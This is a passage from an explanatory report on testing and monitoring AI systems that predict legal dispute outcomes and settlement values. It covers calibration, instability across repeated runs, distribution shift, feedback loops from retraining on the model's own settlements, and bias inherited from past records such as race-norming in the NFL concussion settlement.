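*How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use* (2026) measured the effect in models that predict clicks on online advertisements. In one comparison, the three models' probabilities looked more accurate on a random split than on the following day's data, with calibration errors 55%, 55% and 74% as large. On another day, the figures were 52%, 96% and 117%, so a developer cannot correct a random-split result by a fixed percentage.

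Lera and colleagues trained their model on the 80% of lawsuits that began earliest and tested it on the other 20%, keeping all documents from each lawsuit in the same set. Accuracy was 61%, as described earlier. When they trained on some states and tested on others, it fell to 54%. A service that buys a model trained elsewhere should expect a similar drop in accuracy, or at least check for one.

Splitting by starting date has its own drawback. If a developer collects closed disputes in December 2026, the ones that began that year all ended within months, so the test set contains too many quick settlements and uncontested claims. *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning* (2026) had this problem with clinical trials and sorted them by completion date instead. With disputes, that can mean testing the system on a claim from 2021 after training it on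 rulings from 2024. It is safer to pick a date several years back, train only on disputes that had closed by then, and test on every dispute filed in the following year, once nearly all of them have ended.

The cleanest test uses live disputes. The service records a forecast for each new case, shows it to nobody, and compares it with the eventual result. This takes months, but information about the ruling cannot leak into the forecast because the ruling has not yet been made.

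### Simple rules and human disagreement

A score means little until we compare it with that of a much simpler method. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026) tested models on 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The court had found a violation in 89.8% of them, so a program that always answers "violation" would score 89.8% on these cases, about the same as the vendor's 90%.

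To remove this advantage, Saka also drew a sample of 200 cases, half with violations and half without, and measured how well each method ranked them. Claude Opus 4.8 had an AUROC of 0.83, GPT-5.5 had 0.85, and a simple formula based on word counts, trained on 9,000 older cases, had 0.84. With only 200 cases, these differences could easily be due to chance. Neither language model had received any of the older cases, so they might do better with examples, but a service should still check whether a language model is worth the extra cost.

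For the roof dispute, sensible baselines would be the most common outcome, the past win rate for that type of claim, and the forecast of an experienced case manager who sees the same file. The human comparison can mislead if the person sees too little of the case. In the employment study, two law PhD students scored about 51, well below the best model's 62, but they saw only short summaries, and the model had learned from 32,030 claims how such summaries are worded. A lawyer with the whole file might have done much better than the students or the model.

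Human disagreement also limits how high a model can score without leakage, as the appealed eBay disputes suggested. Suppose two arbitrators separately decide the same 100 closed files and agree on 80. An ideal model, which always gave the answer most arbitrators would give, would match one arbitrator's rulings only 80% to 89% of the time. The match rate would be 80% if 60 of the disputes were clear and the other 40 could equally go either way, and 89% if all 100 were equally uncertain. The vendor's 90% score would be a reason to look for leakage in that service.

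### Checking the probabilities

Negotiators need a probability, so the developer next tests calibration, which is how closely predicted chances match observed frequencies. The developer groups the test disputes by forecast and counts how many the claimants won in each group. Here is an invented example with 200 disputes.

| Average forecast | Disputes | Claimant wins | Observed rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
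| 10% | 40 | 8 | 20% | 10 points |
| 30% | 40 | 14 | 35% | 5 points |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 0 points |
| 70% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 5 points |
| 90% | 40 | 32 | 80% | 10 points |

The expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of disputes in each group, is six points. The model predicted 100 wins and claimants won 100, so it is right on average, but it is overconfident at both ends. A claimant who relied on a 90% forecast would overvalue a $100,000 claim by $10,000.

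Forty disputes are too few to judge one group alone. If the true rate were 80%, the observed rate would often differ from it by six percentage points and sometimes by 12. The top and bottom groups together give stronger evidence. The forecasts implied eight upsets among those 80 disputes, but there were 16. If the forecasts were accurate, that many upsets would happen less than 1% of the time.

On the balanced human rights sample, Saka found calibration errors of 16 points for Opus 4.8 and 21 points for GPT-5.5, both above the 15-point limit for the roof dispute. The errors might be quite different on the court's real mix of cases, about 90% of which end in a finding of a violation. One elaborate system in the study built that 90% rate into its forecasts, and its calibration error on the balanced sample was about 46 points. A service should therefore check calibration on the same mix of disputes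 that it expects to handle.

A developer can often fix poor calibration by using a separate set of past disputes to fit a small correction, such as one that pulls every forecast toward 50%. The correction needs its own test on newer cases.

### Equal accuracy, different losses

Suppose 200 disputes have the same stakes and costs as the one about the roof. The claimant's true chance of winning is 60% in half of them and 40% in the other half. Model A gives those probabilities, while Model B gives 90% and 10%. Both models pick the likelier winner every time, so both are right in 60% of disputes. Now suppose both sides trust the model and settle at the midpoint it implies.

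| True chance | Settlement with model A | Settlement with model B | Average result of a hearing, after costs | Who loses with model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $60,000 | $90,000 | Defendant pays $75,000 | Defendant, by $15,000 |
| 40% | $40,000 | $10,000 | Claimant keeps $25,000 | Claimant, by $15,000 |

With model A, both sides do better than at a hearing. With model B, one side in every dispute does $15,000 worse, which adds up to $3 million. An insurer that looked only at its average payment would miss this difference, because the average is $50,000 with either model.

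The Brier score does detect the difference. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, so lower is better. Model A scores 0.24 and model B scores 0.33. A program that answered 50% every time would score 0.25, which is better than model B.

### Repeating and rewording the same dispute

A language model can give different answers to the same question. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested this on 500 American appeals in which one judge had dissented. They changed the names, summarized the facts and gave each side's best arguments equal strength. They then set the temperature, which controls random variation, to zero and asked each model 20 times who should win each case. Claude 3.5 changed its answer at least once in 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o in 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 in 50.4%.

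A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them. The models had weighed the same arguments differently. A reviewer who sees one well-reasoned draft award could not tell that a second run might have favored the other side.

Those models are now old. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine newer ones on tasks such as spotting toxic or unsafe text. It repeated each question, added a meaningless string of characters to the instructions, or reversed the order of two opposing arguments. On average, verdicts changed 2% to 9% of the time, depending on the model. These rates can't be compared directly with the earlier ones, which count a question as unstable even if its verdict changes only once in 20 runs. Such a question would add little to the rates in *Jagged Judges*. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) shows how much the two measures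 can differ. A fixed version of Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two chatbots' answers to 50 prompts, ten times each. Its verdicts changed 6.4% of the time, but the changes all came from ten prompts, so 20% of the prompts were unstable.

Ten runs may also be too few. If a model gives the minority answer one time in ten, the dispute will look stable in about 35% of ten-run tests and 12% of 20-run tests.

The rewording test gives the model the same facts in different language. A tester can swap the order of the parties' arguments, replace the names, or rewrite a lawyer's letter in the plain prose of someone without a lawyer. The predicted winner should stay the same. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found language models' answers unstable on questions about the ordinary meaning of words in law, which a judge might be tempted to ask them. The tester should also change one fact that ought to matter,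 such as who had to clear the drain, and check that the forecast changes, because a program that always finds for the contractor would pass every other consistency test.

*How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*, from the University of Chicago Law School, describes an experiment in which judges gave inconsistent and sometimes mistaken answers about which jurisdiction's law applied to a case, while AI models applied the rules consistently and correctly. The models are probably better suited to problems with definite rules than to problems that require weighing interests.

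The test set should include disputes on which experts disagree. To find them, a service can ask three arbitrators to decide the same files separately and group the files on which they reach different decisions. A good forecast for these files is near 50%, and a confident one suggests that the system may be overconfident. Asking a second model is a poor substitute for asking arbitrators. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study, pairs of models agreed with each other 70% to 79% of the time, but each model agreed with the court only 46% to 54% of the time.

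### Ninety-nine disputes, three models

In July 2026, Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* reported a test of language models on real consumer disputes. Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, sends some customer complaints to Kleros, an online service in which randomly selected members of the public act as jurors. The complaints include unauthorized withdrawals, failed transfers and disputed charges. The researchers gave language models 99 cases, along with the same instruction files, process and decision rules that the jurors had received.

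| Model | Consumer wins | Platform wins |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 94 |

The article reports that Opus 4.7 came closer than ChatGPT to the jurors' results, but it doesn't give the jurors' win rate or how often each model agreed with the jurors on individual cases. It also doesn't give the rate at which the two models agreed with each other, although the totals imply that it was between 83% and 89%.

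The two versions of Claude agreed on 88 of the 99 cases (88.9%), but two programs with these win rates would agree on about 82% even if their decisions were unrelated, because the platform nearly always wins. Of the 14 consumers who won with Opus 4.7, ten lost with Opus 4.8, and only one who had lost with Opus 4.7 won with Opus 4.8. The researchers did not run a repeat test to measure ordinary variation, but two runs of an unchanged model should differ equally often in each direction, and a split as uneven as ten to one would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

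The models' written reasons suggest what changed. In one case, a customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card unused since 2022, and Lemon produced no evidence that the customer had authorized it. Opus 4.7 treated this as a strong sign of fraud. Opus 4.8 found Lemon's defense weak but still required the customer to prove the claim. Opus 4.8 also read ambiguous contract terms in the platform's favor, whereas many legal systems read unclear standard terms against the business that wrote them.

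The article proposes panels of several models to average out such tendencies. Averaging works only if the models lean in different directions, and all three models here favored the platform, though most of the complaints may have deserved that outcome. The article's three authors all hold positions at Kleros, which has an interest in how people choose decision-makers.

### When to refuse to deploy

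A system that fails on some disputes may still be usable for others. Saka tuned one to decide only the clearest human rights cases and send the rest to a person. It was right in 96.8% of the cases it decided, and its unreviewed errors made up 0.5% of all cases, which implies that it decided only about one case in six. Saka works for a legal AI company, and the inputs came from finished judgments, so a service should expect worse results with real case files.

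A service should refuse to use a system for any type of dispute in which one of these conditions holds:

- Nobody can show what information the model had at the moment of prediction, or the only test used a random split.
- The model does no better on newer disputes than a simple rule that costs almost nothing.
- It agrees with past rulings more often than human disagreement should allow, and nobody can explain why.
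- In any range of forecasts that people will act on, the calibration gap exceeds half the two sides' combined hearing costs divided by the amount at stake. The limit is 15 points for the roof dispute, but only five for a $40,000 claim that would cost each side $2,000 to hear.
- Repeating or rewording a dispute changes the winner more often than the service would accept from its own arbitrators.
- The results are good on average but poor for an identifiable group of parties.
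- The vendor can replace the model without giving the service time to run the tests again.
- The service has too few recent disputes to check these points.

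## Detecting when new cases differ from past ones

A system can pass all these tests and still be wrong a few months later. Suppose the dispute service starts using its model in January, and in March a new statute makes roofing contractors responsible for keeping drains clear for two years after the work. Gaps in the cleaning records used to lower the owner's chance of winning. They no longer matter, but the model still counts them against the owner, and nothing about the new files looks unusual.

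This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model learned from and the cases it now handles. The right response depends on what has changed.

### Three kinds of shift

Sometimes only the mix of cases changes. A service may have trained its model on disputes about warehouse roofs and now receive mostly disputes about solar panels on houses. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this covariate shift if the same facts still lead to the same results. A covariate is an input to the model. A perfect model would still predict the results correctly, but a real one trained on few solar panel cases may predict them badly.

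The outcome rate can change too. Suppose a higher filing fee deters half of the claimants who would have lost. If claimants used to win 50 of every 100 cases, they now win 50 of every 75, or 67%. This is called prior probability shift, or label shift, as long as winning claims still look like past winning claims and losing claims still look like past losing ones.

The drainage statute changes the link between the facts and the outcome, a change researchers call concept shift. A leading ruling or new decision-makers can have the same effect. In Zambrano's French custody study, a model trained on one judge's rulings had an F1 score of 83.5 on that judge's cases and between 66.9 and 84.8 on the cases of 12 other judges. A service that replaces half its arbitrators may therefore need to retest its model even if the law and the disputes stay the same.

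One event can cause all three. The statute may also encourage more owners to claim, and more of them to claim with good reason.

### Correcting for a different outcome rate

A changed outcome rate is the easiest kind of difference to correct, because the developer doesn't have to retrain the model. In Tamura's Japanese records, for example, 62.8% of banking disputes settled, compared with 27.9% of life insurance disputes. Suppose a model trained on cases with the higher rate gives a new case a 60% chance of settling. If the new case comes from a group where only 27.9% settle, the developer needs to lower that forecast.

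The odds of settlement are the chance that a case settles divided by the chance that it doesn't. By Bayes' theorem, the odds given the facts of a case equal the odds before considering those facts, multiplied by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is how common the facts are among settled cases divided by how common they are among unsettled ones.

In the original setting, the odds of settlement before looking at the facts are 0.628 / 0.372, or 1.69. The model's 60% forecast gives odds of 0.60 / 0.40, or 1.50. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.50 / 1.69, or 0.89. The facts slightly reduce the chance of settlement, from 62.8% to 60%, even though the forecast is still above 50%.

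In the new setting, the starting odds are 0.279 / 0.721, or 0.387. Multiplying by 0.89 gives 0.344, and converting back to a probability gives 0.344 / 1.344, or about 26%. In general, if *π* is the old outcome rate and *π*′ the new one,

new odds = old odds × [*π*′ / (1 − *π*′)] / [*π* / (1 − *π*)].

The correction is only as accurate as the original 60%. In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) point out that neural networks often give poorly calibrated probabilities, and they recommend fixing the calibration first. They also use an older method to estimate an unknown outcome rate. It starts with a guess at the rate, uses that guess to correct the forecasts for all the new cases, averages the corrected forecasts to get a better guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing.

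The formula also assumes that the likelihood ratio is the same in both settings, which means that settled cases in one look like settled cases in the other, and so do unsettled cases. This assumption is doubtful for banking and life insurance, because customers complain about different things. It is more plausible for the same service in two consecutive years.

Differences in record-keeping can break the assumption even when the disputes are identical. Tamura left out cases with only brief summaries. If the rules that inferred missing outcomes also overlooked some settlements, and the true settlement rate for life insurance were 40%, the corrected forecast would be 37% instead of 26%. And if one institution wrote longer summaries for cases that settled, the model could learn that length predicts settlement, which would be wrong at other institutions.

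Such differences can be large. Lera and colleagues found a settlement rate of 34%, while an earlier study estimated two-thirds for two federal districts. Lera and colleagues attribute the gap to settlements recorded as dismissals. A developer who adjusted a forecast from one rate to the other would mostly be correcting for how clerks fill in dockets. Before using the formula, it makes sense to have one person classify the outcomes in a sample of files from both places.

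### How much legal models lose

No formula can correct for a changed link between facts and outcomes, because the old cases contain no information about the new rule. Ovcharov (2026), in *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, trained language models on Ukrainian civil and commercial judgments from 2008 to 2013 and tested them on judgments from 2022 to 2026, after Russia's full-scale invasion. The models had to predict whether the court granted a claim in full, in part or not at all. One model's F1 score fell from 68.2 on the older cases to 41.0 on the newer ones, where random guessing would score about 33.

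Part of that fall occurred because the wartime cases are harder to predict. The same model scored only 59.1 on them even when Ovcharov trained it on wartime cases. The outdated training data accounts for about 18 of the 27 lost points. War and martial law make this an extreme example. The inputs also came from finished judgments, so leaked information about the outcomes may have inflated the scores.

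Updating the models by training them on each period in date order raised their scores on the newest cases by 16.5 to 19.0 points, and they still did well on the oldest. Training in the reverse order lowered scores on the newest cases by 12.2 to 14.3 points. Ovcharov suggests that new law mostly adds to old law, so recent judgments still contain much of what a model needs for older ones.

Statutes change so often that new cases commonly fall under different law from past ones. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, checked 156,650 decisions by Thai courts and found that 50.7% cited law that parliament has since amended or repealed. In one case, a woman died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed her old-age payment. The court refused the claim in 2014 because the statute didn't list siblings as heirs. A 2015 amendment added them, so a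 model that used the current text ruled in the sister's favour.

Not every amendment to a law affects a model's performance. Giving 13 models the current text instead of the text in force at the time lowered their scores by an average of 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. The loss was 0.79 points where the current law no longer contained the provision, 0.45 where the rule itself had changed, and zero where only the wording had changed. A service should therefore have a lawyer sort amendments by their effect on disputes instead of suspending its model after each one.

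An old statute can also still govern some cases after a new one takes effect. If the contractor built the roof before the drainage statute took effect, the old rule may still apply at a hearing years later. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on Chinese civil judgments issued after the country's Civil Code took effect in 2021. Each model had to identify the provisions that applied and the correct version of each. All nine scored above 70% on cases under the new code but below 25% on cases under the earlier statutes.

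The models could recognize both versions of the law, correctly identifying which statute a provision came from at least 88% of the time. A brief hint about the timing of the law raised one setting of Gemini 3.1 Pro from 13% to 50% on old-law cases, but Claude Opus 4.6 remained below 14%. Newer models may do better, although more reasoning effort didn't consistently help the ones in the study. The safest approach is for a person or ordinary code to use the date of the events to determine which version applies, then give the model only that text.

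Other tests found the opposite error. *LawShift*, a benchmark covering 31 types of statutory change, found that five leading judgment-prediction models responded poorly to revisions. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) describes them as falling back on outdated concepts from their training. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), GPT-5.2 answered all 20 questions on established contract topics correctly but only seven of ten on a 2018 amendment and related developments. Although that test was small, the results mean a service can't assume that models always favor the newer or the older law.

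Moving a model to another jurisdiction has mixed results. Ovcharov found that training first on Swiss judgments raised scores on Ukrainian ones by 3 to 10 points, but scores still fell by about 20 points over time. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) trained models to judge legal answers, mainly using criminal law from the Australian state of Victoria. On American questions, one model improved by 16.2 percentage points on applying a housing statute, but by only 4.3 on bar exam questions, which involve more complex situations. The models seem to have learned more about checking an answer against a supplied text, which is useful in any jurisdiction, than about law that applies abroad.

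*CrossLex* (2026) reports that models given one set of facts and several jurisdictions often produced plausible conclusions but matched them to the wrong jurisdiction. A party who checks only whether a conclusion sounds legally plausible would miss this error.

### When forecasts change the next round of cases

The model itself can also cause a shift, even if nothing about the roofs, the drains or the law changes. Suppose past settlements average $60,000 and the model proposes that figure. The insurer's staff treat it as a ceiling, so new settlements average $57,000. The developer retrains the model on those settlements alone, and it now proposes $57,000. If each round of settlements averages 5% less than the one before, the fifth round averages $60,000 × 0.95⁵, or about $46,400.

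Retraining on all the rounds together slows the fall. If each round has as many cases as the original history, the fifth round averages about $53,400. The average still falls because each new round averages less than the model's latest figure.

Researchers call a prediction performative if people's reactions to it change what happens. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, notes that such a prediction can defeat or fulfill itself. A traffic forecast can turn out wrong because drivers crowd onto the recommended route, while a recommended video gets more views because people see it first. A trusted settlement figure probably tends to fulfill itself, as the video recommendation does.

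Hardt assumes that each outcome has a component that doesn't depend on the model, called the stable signal, and another that does. For settlements, we can write

next average = *m* + *b* × current figure,

where *m* is the part that comes from outside the model, such as the evidence and the law, and *b* is the strength of the model's influence. In the first example, *m* is zero and *b* is 0.95. Now suppose that *m* is $27,000 and *b* is 0.5. Settlements still fall by 5% in the first round, but then the two loops diverge.

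| Round | No outside influence | With outside influence |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| 1 | $57,000 | $57,000 |
| 2 | $54,150 | $55,500 |
| 3 | $51,400 | $54,750 |
| 4 | $48,900 | $54,400 |
| 5 | $46,400 | $54,200 |

The second loop approaches *m* / (1 − *b*), or $54,000, and the remaining distance halves each round. *Performative Prediction* (2020) introduced the term "performatively stable" for a model that has reached such a point. The model fits the data that its own use produces, so retraining no longer changes it. Stability doesn't make the figure right, because at $54,000 the model would predict average settlements perfectly even if the parties would have settled at $60,000 without it.

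Earlier theory guaranteed that retraining would reach a stable point only if the model's influence was small enough. Hardt proves that even a weak stable signal is enough for retraining to reach one if training penalizes large predictions enough. With such a penalty, the model recovers the relative sizes of the claims but not necessarily their dollar values, so its figures would need rescaling before anyone used them as offers.

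Developers can also use the theory to measure the loop, by dividing each fall in the average by the fall in the round before. In the second example, the average falls by $3,000 and then by $1,500, so *b* is 0.5. In the first, it falls by $3,000 and then by $2,850, so *b* is 0.95. This works only if nothing else changes between rounds, and with real settlements each average needs enough cases to keep random variation small.

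In practice, the loop has limits. Experienced lawyers value claims themselves, and arbitrators who never see the model still rule independently. The owner's walk-away value should also set a floor for settlements. With the original costs, the owner would do better at a hearing than with anything under $45,000, so a sixth round at about $44,100 should fail. But an owner who relies only on the model to value the claim won't know that. And if the well-informed owners go to hearings, the settlements left for retraining come from people who accepted less.

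### A real system that learned from its own settlements

The American insurer Allstate used a program called Colossus to help value injuries from car accidents. A 2010 agreement with insurance regulators, attached to the Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010), describes how it worked. An adjuster entered the medical details, about 10,000 rules converted them into severity points, and a curve converted the points into dollars. Every 12 to 18 months, Allstate checked the curve against recent settlements and updated it.

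Under the procedure in the agreement, staff divide the total that Allstate paid by the total that Colossus recommended. If the ratio is below 0.98 or above 1.02, they generally adjust the curve to bring the ratio back to 1. If adjusters paid 5% less than the program recommended, the ratio would be 0.95, and staff would usually lower the curve. If adjusters then kept paying 5% less than each new recommendation, five updates that each looked like good maintenance would reduce a $60,000 claim to $46,400 in about five to eight years.

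The regulators didn't find that this had happened. They had data on nearly two million claims and identified no institutional underpayment, though they reviewed no individual claim files. They wanted closer supervision of how Allstate chose the claims for each update.

The choice of cases for each update determines how much outside information the program receives. Romano and Hunter (2012) argue in *Low Ball* that an insurer can lower future offers by leaving out jury verdicts and unusually high settlements. Romano had been in charge of these updates at Allstate before he joined a consumer group. Juries don't see the program's recommendations, so their verdicts are among the few figures it can't influence. The report is advocacy and doesn't measure how often insurers did this, but the mechanism is sound. Developers should have to justify every exclusion from the retraining data and show how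 it changes the average.

### Monitoring the system in use

No standard procedure exists for detecting these problems. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, reviewed three workshops and the literature on monitoring AI after deployment and found repeated calls for more guidance. A dispute service should use several methods together, because each one misses changes that another can detect.

Input checks are the fastest. Every week, the service compares new disputes with the training cases on features such as claim size, type of defect and whether each side has a lawyer. This should detect the arrival of solar panels, but not the drainage statute, which leaves the case files unchanged.

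Input checks also produce false alarms. With 22 independent checks that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one will go off 68% of the time. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), which tested a model of mental health outcomes with 22 inputs, found occasional alarms unrelated to the real change. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) adds that an input can change without making the model less accurate. More advanced methods, such as the one in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), are designed to ignore harmless changes, but their guarantees depend on assumptions that might not hold after a new statute.

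Comparing forecasts with actual outcomes can reveal a change of any kind, but the outcomes arrive late. In the mental health simulation, an outcome-based alarm went off soon after the model got worse if results were available immediately, but never if they took a year. The earliest results can look too good, because easy disputes usually end first. If most disputes settle, there will also be few rulings to check forecasts against.

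An alarm can miss a serious decline in accuracy when it has few rulings to check. Suppose the model's accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, and the service sets its alarm to give a false warning in no more than about one in 20 quarters. With 25 rulings per quarter, the alarm would detect the decline in any given quarter only about a third of the time. With 100 rulings, it would do so about 70% of the time.

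To detect a feedback loop, the service needs some disputes that the model hasn't influenced. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, propose this for medicine, where a risk score can lead doctors to treat patients who then stay healthy. A new model trained on those patients might rate their symptoms as harmless. To prevent this, they suggest keeping a random group of patients, called a holdout set, whose treatment doesn't depend on the score. A larger group makes the next model better but leaves more people without the benefit of the current one.

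A dispute service could randomly choose one dispute in ten, record the model's forecast without showing it to anyone, and let the parties negotiate as before. If those disputes settle for $60,000 on average and comparable ones with the model settle for $54,000, the model is probably lowering settlements. If settlements typically differ from the average by $20,000, the standard error for a group of 50 is about $2,800, so a $6,000 gap would probably be detectable but a $3,000 gap wouldn't. The comparison can also fail to show the effect if the insurer's staff remember the model's figures from other cases and use them in the disputes where the forecast is hidden.

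Slow changes are especially easy to overlook. In *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention*, Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025) estimate how a model's accuracy changes as its inputs gradually shift, and ask people to label cases where the estimate is most uncertain. A service could choose files for its arbitrators to decide independently in the same way. It should also choose some files at random, because the estimate can be wrong even where its measured uncertainty is low.

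Abstention means the system gives no forecast and sends the dispute to a person. It could abstain when a file has few close matches in the case history or involves a new type of contract. But a roof dispute under the new drainage statute might closely match hundreds of cases decided before it took effect, and the model would give a confident forecast. So the system also needs a list of legal changes and the types of dispute each one affects, which a lawyer keeps up to date.

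Retraining can correct for a real shift, but it can also hide one, because a model trained on the latest settlements will fit them well even if the previous model pushed them down. Each retraining set should therefore include rulings, holdout disputes and older cases, with the law in force recorded for each. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes a similar result for models that generate data: retraining converges if little enough of the earlier models' output enters the new training set. After a new statute, there may be no relevant rulings for a year or more, and retraining before then would only teach the model the old rule again.

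The service should also keep the first version of the model and run it on new disputes without showing anyone the results. If the first version proposes $60,000 for a claim and the current one proposes $46,400, someone should find out why they differ.

Finally, the service needs to decide in advance when it will stop using the model for a type of dispute. It could stop when:

- a statute or leading ruling that changes the outcome of such disputes takes effect;
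- the calibration gap exceeds the limit the service set before deployment;
- settlements with the model differ from those in the holdout group by more than an agreed amount;
- too few outcomes arrive to check any of this for two quarters in a row.

These rules can fail if the service compares each period only with the one before. A limit of 10% would never stop a loop that lowers settlements by 5% per round, even though settlements would fall by 23% over five rounds. The limits should apply to the change since the model's first day of use as well as since its last update.

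## Finding and reducing bias inherited from past settlements

Limiting how far a model may differ from its first version helps only if the first version was fair. If one group of claimants has always settled for less than another with equally good claims, a model trained on those settlements will learn the difference, and comparing its figures with past settlements will not reveal it.

### How bias gets into the records

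Some claimants can't afford to wait. Suppose the roof hearing is a year away and would leave the owner with $45,000 on average after costs. An owner who has to borrow at 25% interest until then should value that at $36,000 today. If the contractor would still pay up to $75,000, the midpoint between the two figures falls from $60,000 to $55,500, although the evidence about the roof is the same. A group with smaller savings will therefore tend to settle for less, and the files probably won't record why.

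Insurers and large companies also negotiate the same kind of claim again and again. They know the usual settlement amount, and they can afford to fight one claim to discourage others. Most claimants negotiate only once, but a lawyer who regularly handles such claims can make up much of the difference, so a group with less access to lawyers is likely to do worse.

Unequal pay has a more direct effect, because compensation for an injury often depends on lost earnings. Two people with the same injury can receive different amounts because employers paid one of them less.

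Past decision-makers may also have favored one group. Czech law on child custody is neutral between mothers and fathers, but mothers received sole custody in 86.6% of cases in 2012 and 64.5% in 2024, according to official statistics cited in *Gender Bias in LLMs* (Harašta, Vašina and colleagues, 2026). These figures don't prove discrimination, since mothers may have been doing more of the childcare. But a model trained on cases from all those years would apply the older pattern to a father who goes to court today.

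Settlement records can hide bias because they leave out claims that nobody brought. Suppose one group finds it harder to sue, so its members bring only strong claims, worth $66,000 on average, while the other group's claims average $60,000. If both groups settle for an average of $60,000, their settlements look equal, but the first group is getting an average of $6,000 too little per claim.

### Why removing group membership isn't enough

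Suppose groups A and B are the same size and have equally strong claims. Every claim from group A settled for $60,000 and every claim from group B for $48,000. The developer removes group membership from the data but keeps the postcode, perhaps because repair costs vary by area. There are two postcodes, North and South. Group A makes up 80% of the claimants in North, and group B makes up 80% in South.

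The model's best forecast for each postcode is the average settlement there:

- North: 0.8 × $60,000 + 0.2 × $48,000 = $57,600
- South: 0.2 × $60,000 + 0.8 × $48,000 = $50,400

Since 80% of group A lives in North, its average forecast is 0.8 × $57,600 + 0.2 × $50,400, or $56,160. Group B's is $51,840. A gap of $4,320 remains even though group membership was not an input to the model. Postcode is a proxy, meaning a permitted input that carries information about a characteristic the model should not use.

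If *q* is the larger group's share of each postcode, the fraction of the original gap that remains is (2*q* − 1)². When *q* is 80%, 36% of the $12,000 gap remains, or $4,320, and when *q* is 95%, 81% remains, or $9,720. A model with many inputs, such as a claimant's employer, clinic and first language, may be able to infer group membership much more accurately than from a postcode alone.

Measuring accuracy against past settlements makes the problem worse. The last column below gives the root mean square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors.

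| Input to the model | Average forecast, group A | Average forecast, group B | Gap | Typical error against past settlements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group membership | $60,000 | $48,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| Postcode | $56,160 | $51,840 | $4,320 | $4,800 |
| Neither | $54,000 | $54,000 | $0 | $6,000 |

The most discriminatory model has a perfect score. Breaking the errors down by group doesn't help either. The postcode model's forecasts are $3,840 above past settlements for group B and $3,840 below them for group A, so a developer who corrected these differences would restore the full $12,000 gap. If every claim was worth $60,000, the postcode model undervalues group B's claims by $8,160 and group A's by $3,840.

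### Race-adjusted scores in the football settlement

People can also write a group difference directly into a payment formula. The US National Football League (NFL) agreed to compensate former players with dementia and other brain diseases. A player claiming for dementia had to show how far his mental abilities had declined. The players' *Brief in Support of Motion for Relief Under Article XXVII* describes how the program measured this. The brief presents one side's case, but it quotes the agreement and a decision by the special masters, who helped the court oversee the program.

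Clinicians converted each test result into a T-score. On this scale, 50 is the average for a reference population and ten points equal one standard deviation. To be placed in the milder of the two levels of dementia that qualified for payment, a player generally had to score about 17 or 18 points below his expected level in at least two of five areas of mental function.

Many clinicians used different reference populations for Black and White players. In a hypothetical example, two players each score 31 on a test with a standard deviation of ten, and the reference average is 50 for White players and 44 for Black players. The White player's T-score is 31, while the Black player's is 50 + (31 − 44), or 37. If the cutoff is 32, only the White player counts as impaired. For Najeh Davenport, one of the two players who brought the motion, the special masters found that the adjustment would have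 moved one score by almost a full standard deviation. Race could also affect the estimate of a player's ability before his injuries, so it could count against him twice.

According to the brief, the agreement mentioned race-adjusted data but didn't require it. In 2017, the NFL and the players' lead lawyers wrote a confidential guide recommending the full adjustment, and the NFL later appealed some awards to Black players whose clinicians had left it out. *Neuropsychological test performance of former American football players* explains that psychologists had long used race as a stand-in for social and economic factors associated with test results. A clinician can weigh an adjusted score against what they know about the patient, but a payment formula applies the cutoff to everyone.

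Davenport and Kevin Henry sued in 2020. The judge wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Order* (2021) that the court "remains concerned about the race-norming issue". PBS reported that she dismissed the lawsuit but told the parties to address the problem, and later approved the changes they negotiated. According to Good Morning America's *NFL, former players reach agreement to end race-norming in concussion settlement program*, the agreement ended the use of race norms and the use of race to estimate earlier ability.

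The program then rescored the tests of 646 Black men, and nearly half qualified for benefits, according to WHYY's *More Black NFL retirees win dementia cases in rescored tests* (2022). Most of those who qualified had milder dementia and could get up to $35,000 in testing and treatment. A smaller group qualified for awards averaging more than $600,000. The 646 men had the strongest cases, so the share who qualify is probably lower among the thousands of others who could ask for a new score.

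People chose the formula, and the reference data came from people who had taken the tests, so no model had learned from past claims. But a model trained on claims decided under that formula would learn to predict worse outcomes for Black players. This would happen even without race as an input if other inputs revealed it. Rescoring was possible because the formula could be applied again to the original test results. A database that recorded only "claim denied" would have been much harder to correct.

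### Earnings tables

American courts often estimate lost earnings from statistical tables. *Torts and Discrimination* (Avraham and Yuracko, 2017) describes three kinds that can differ by race and sex: tables of wages, life expectancy and years spent working. The tables matter most for children, who have no earnings of their own to use instead.

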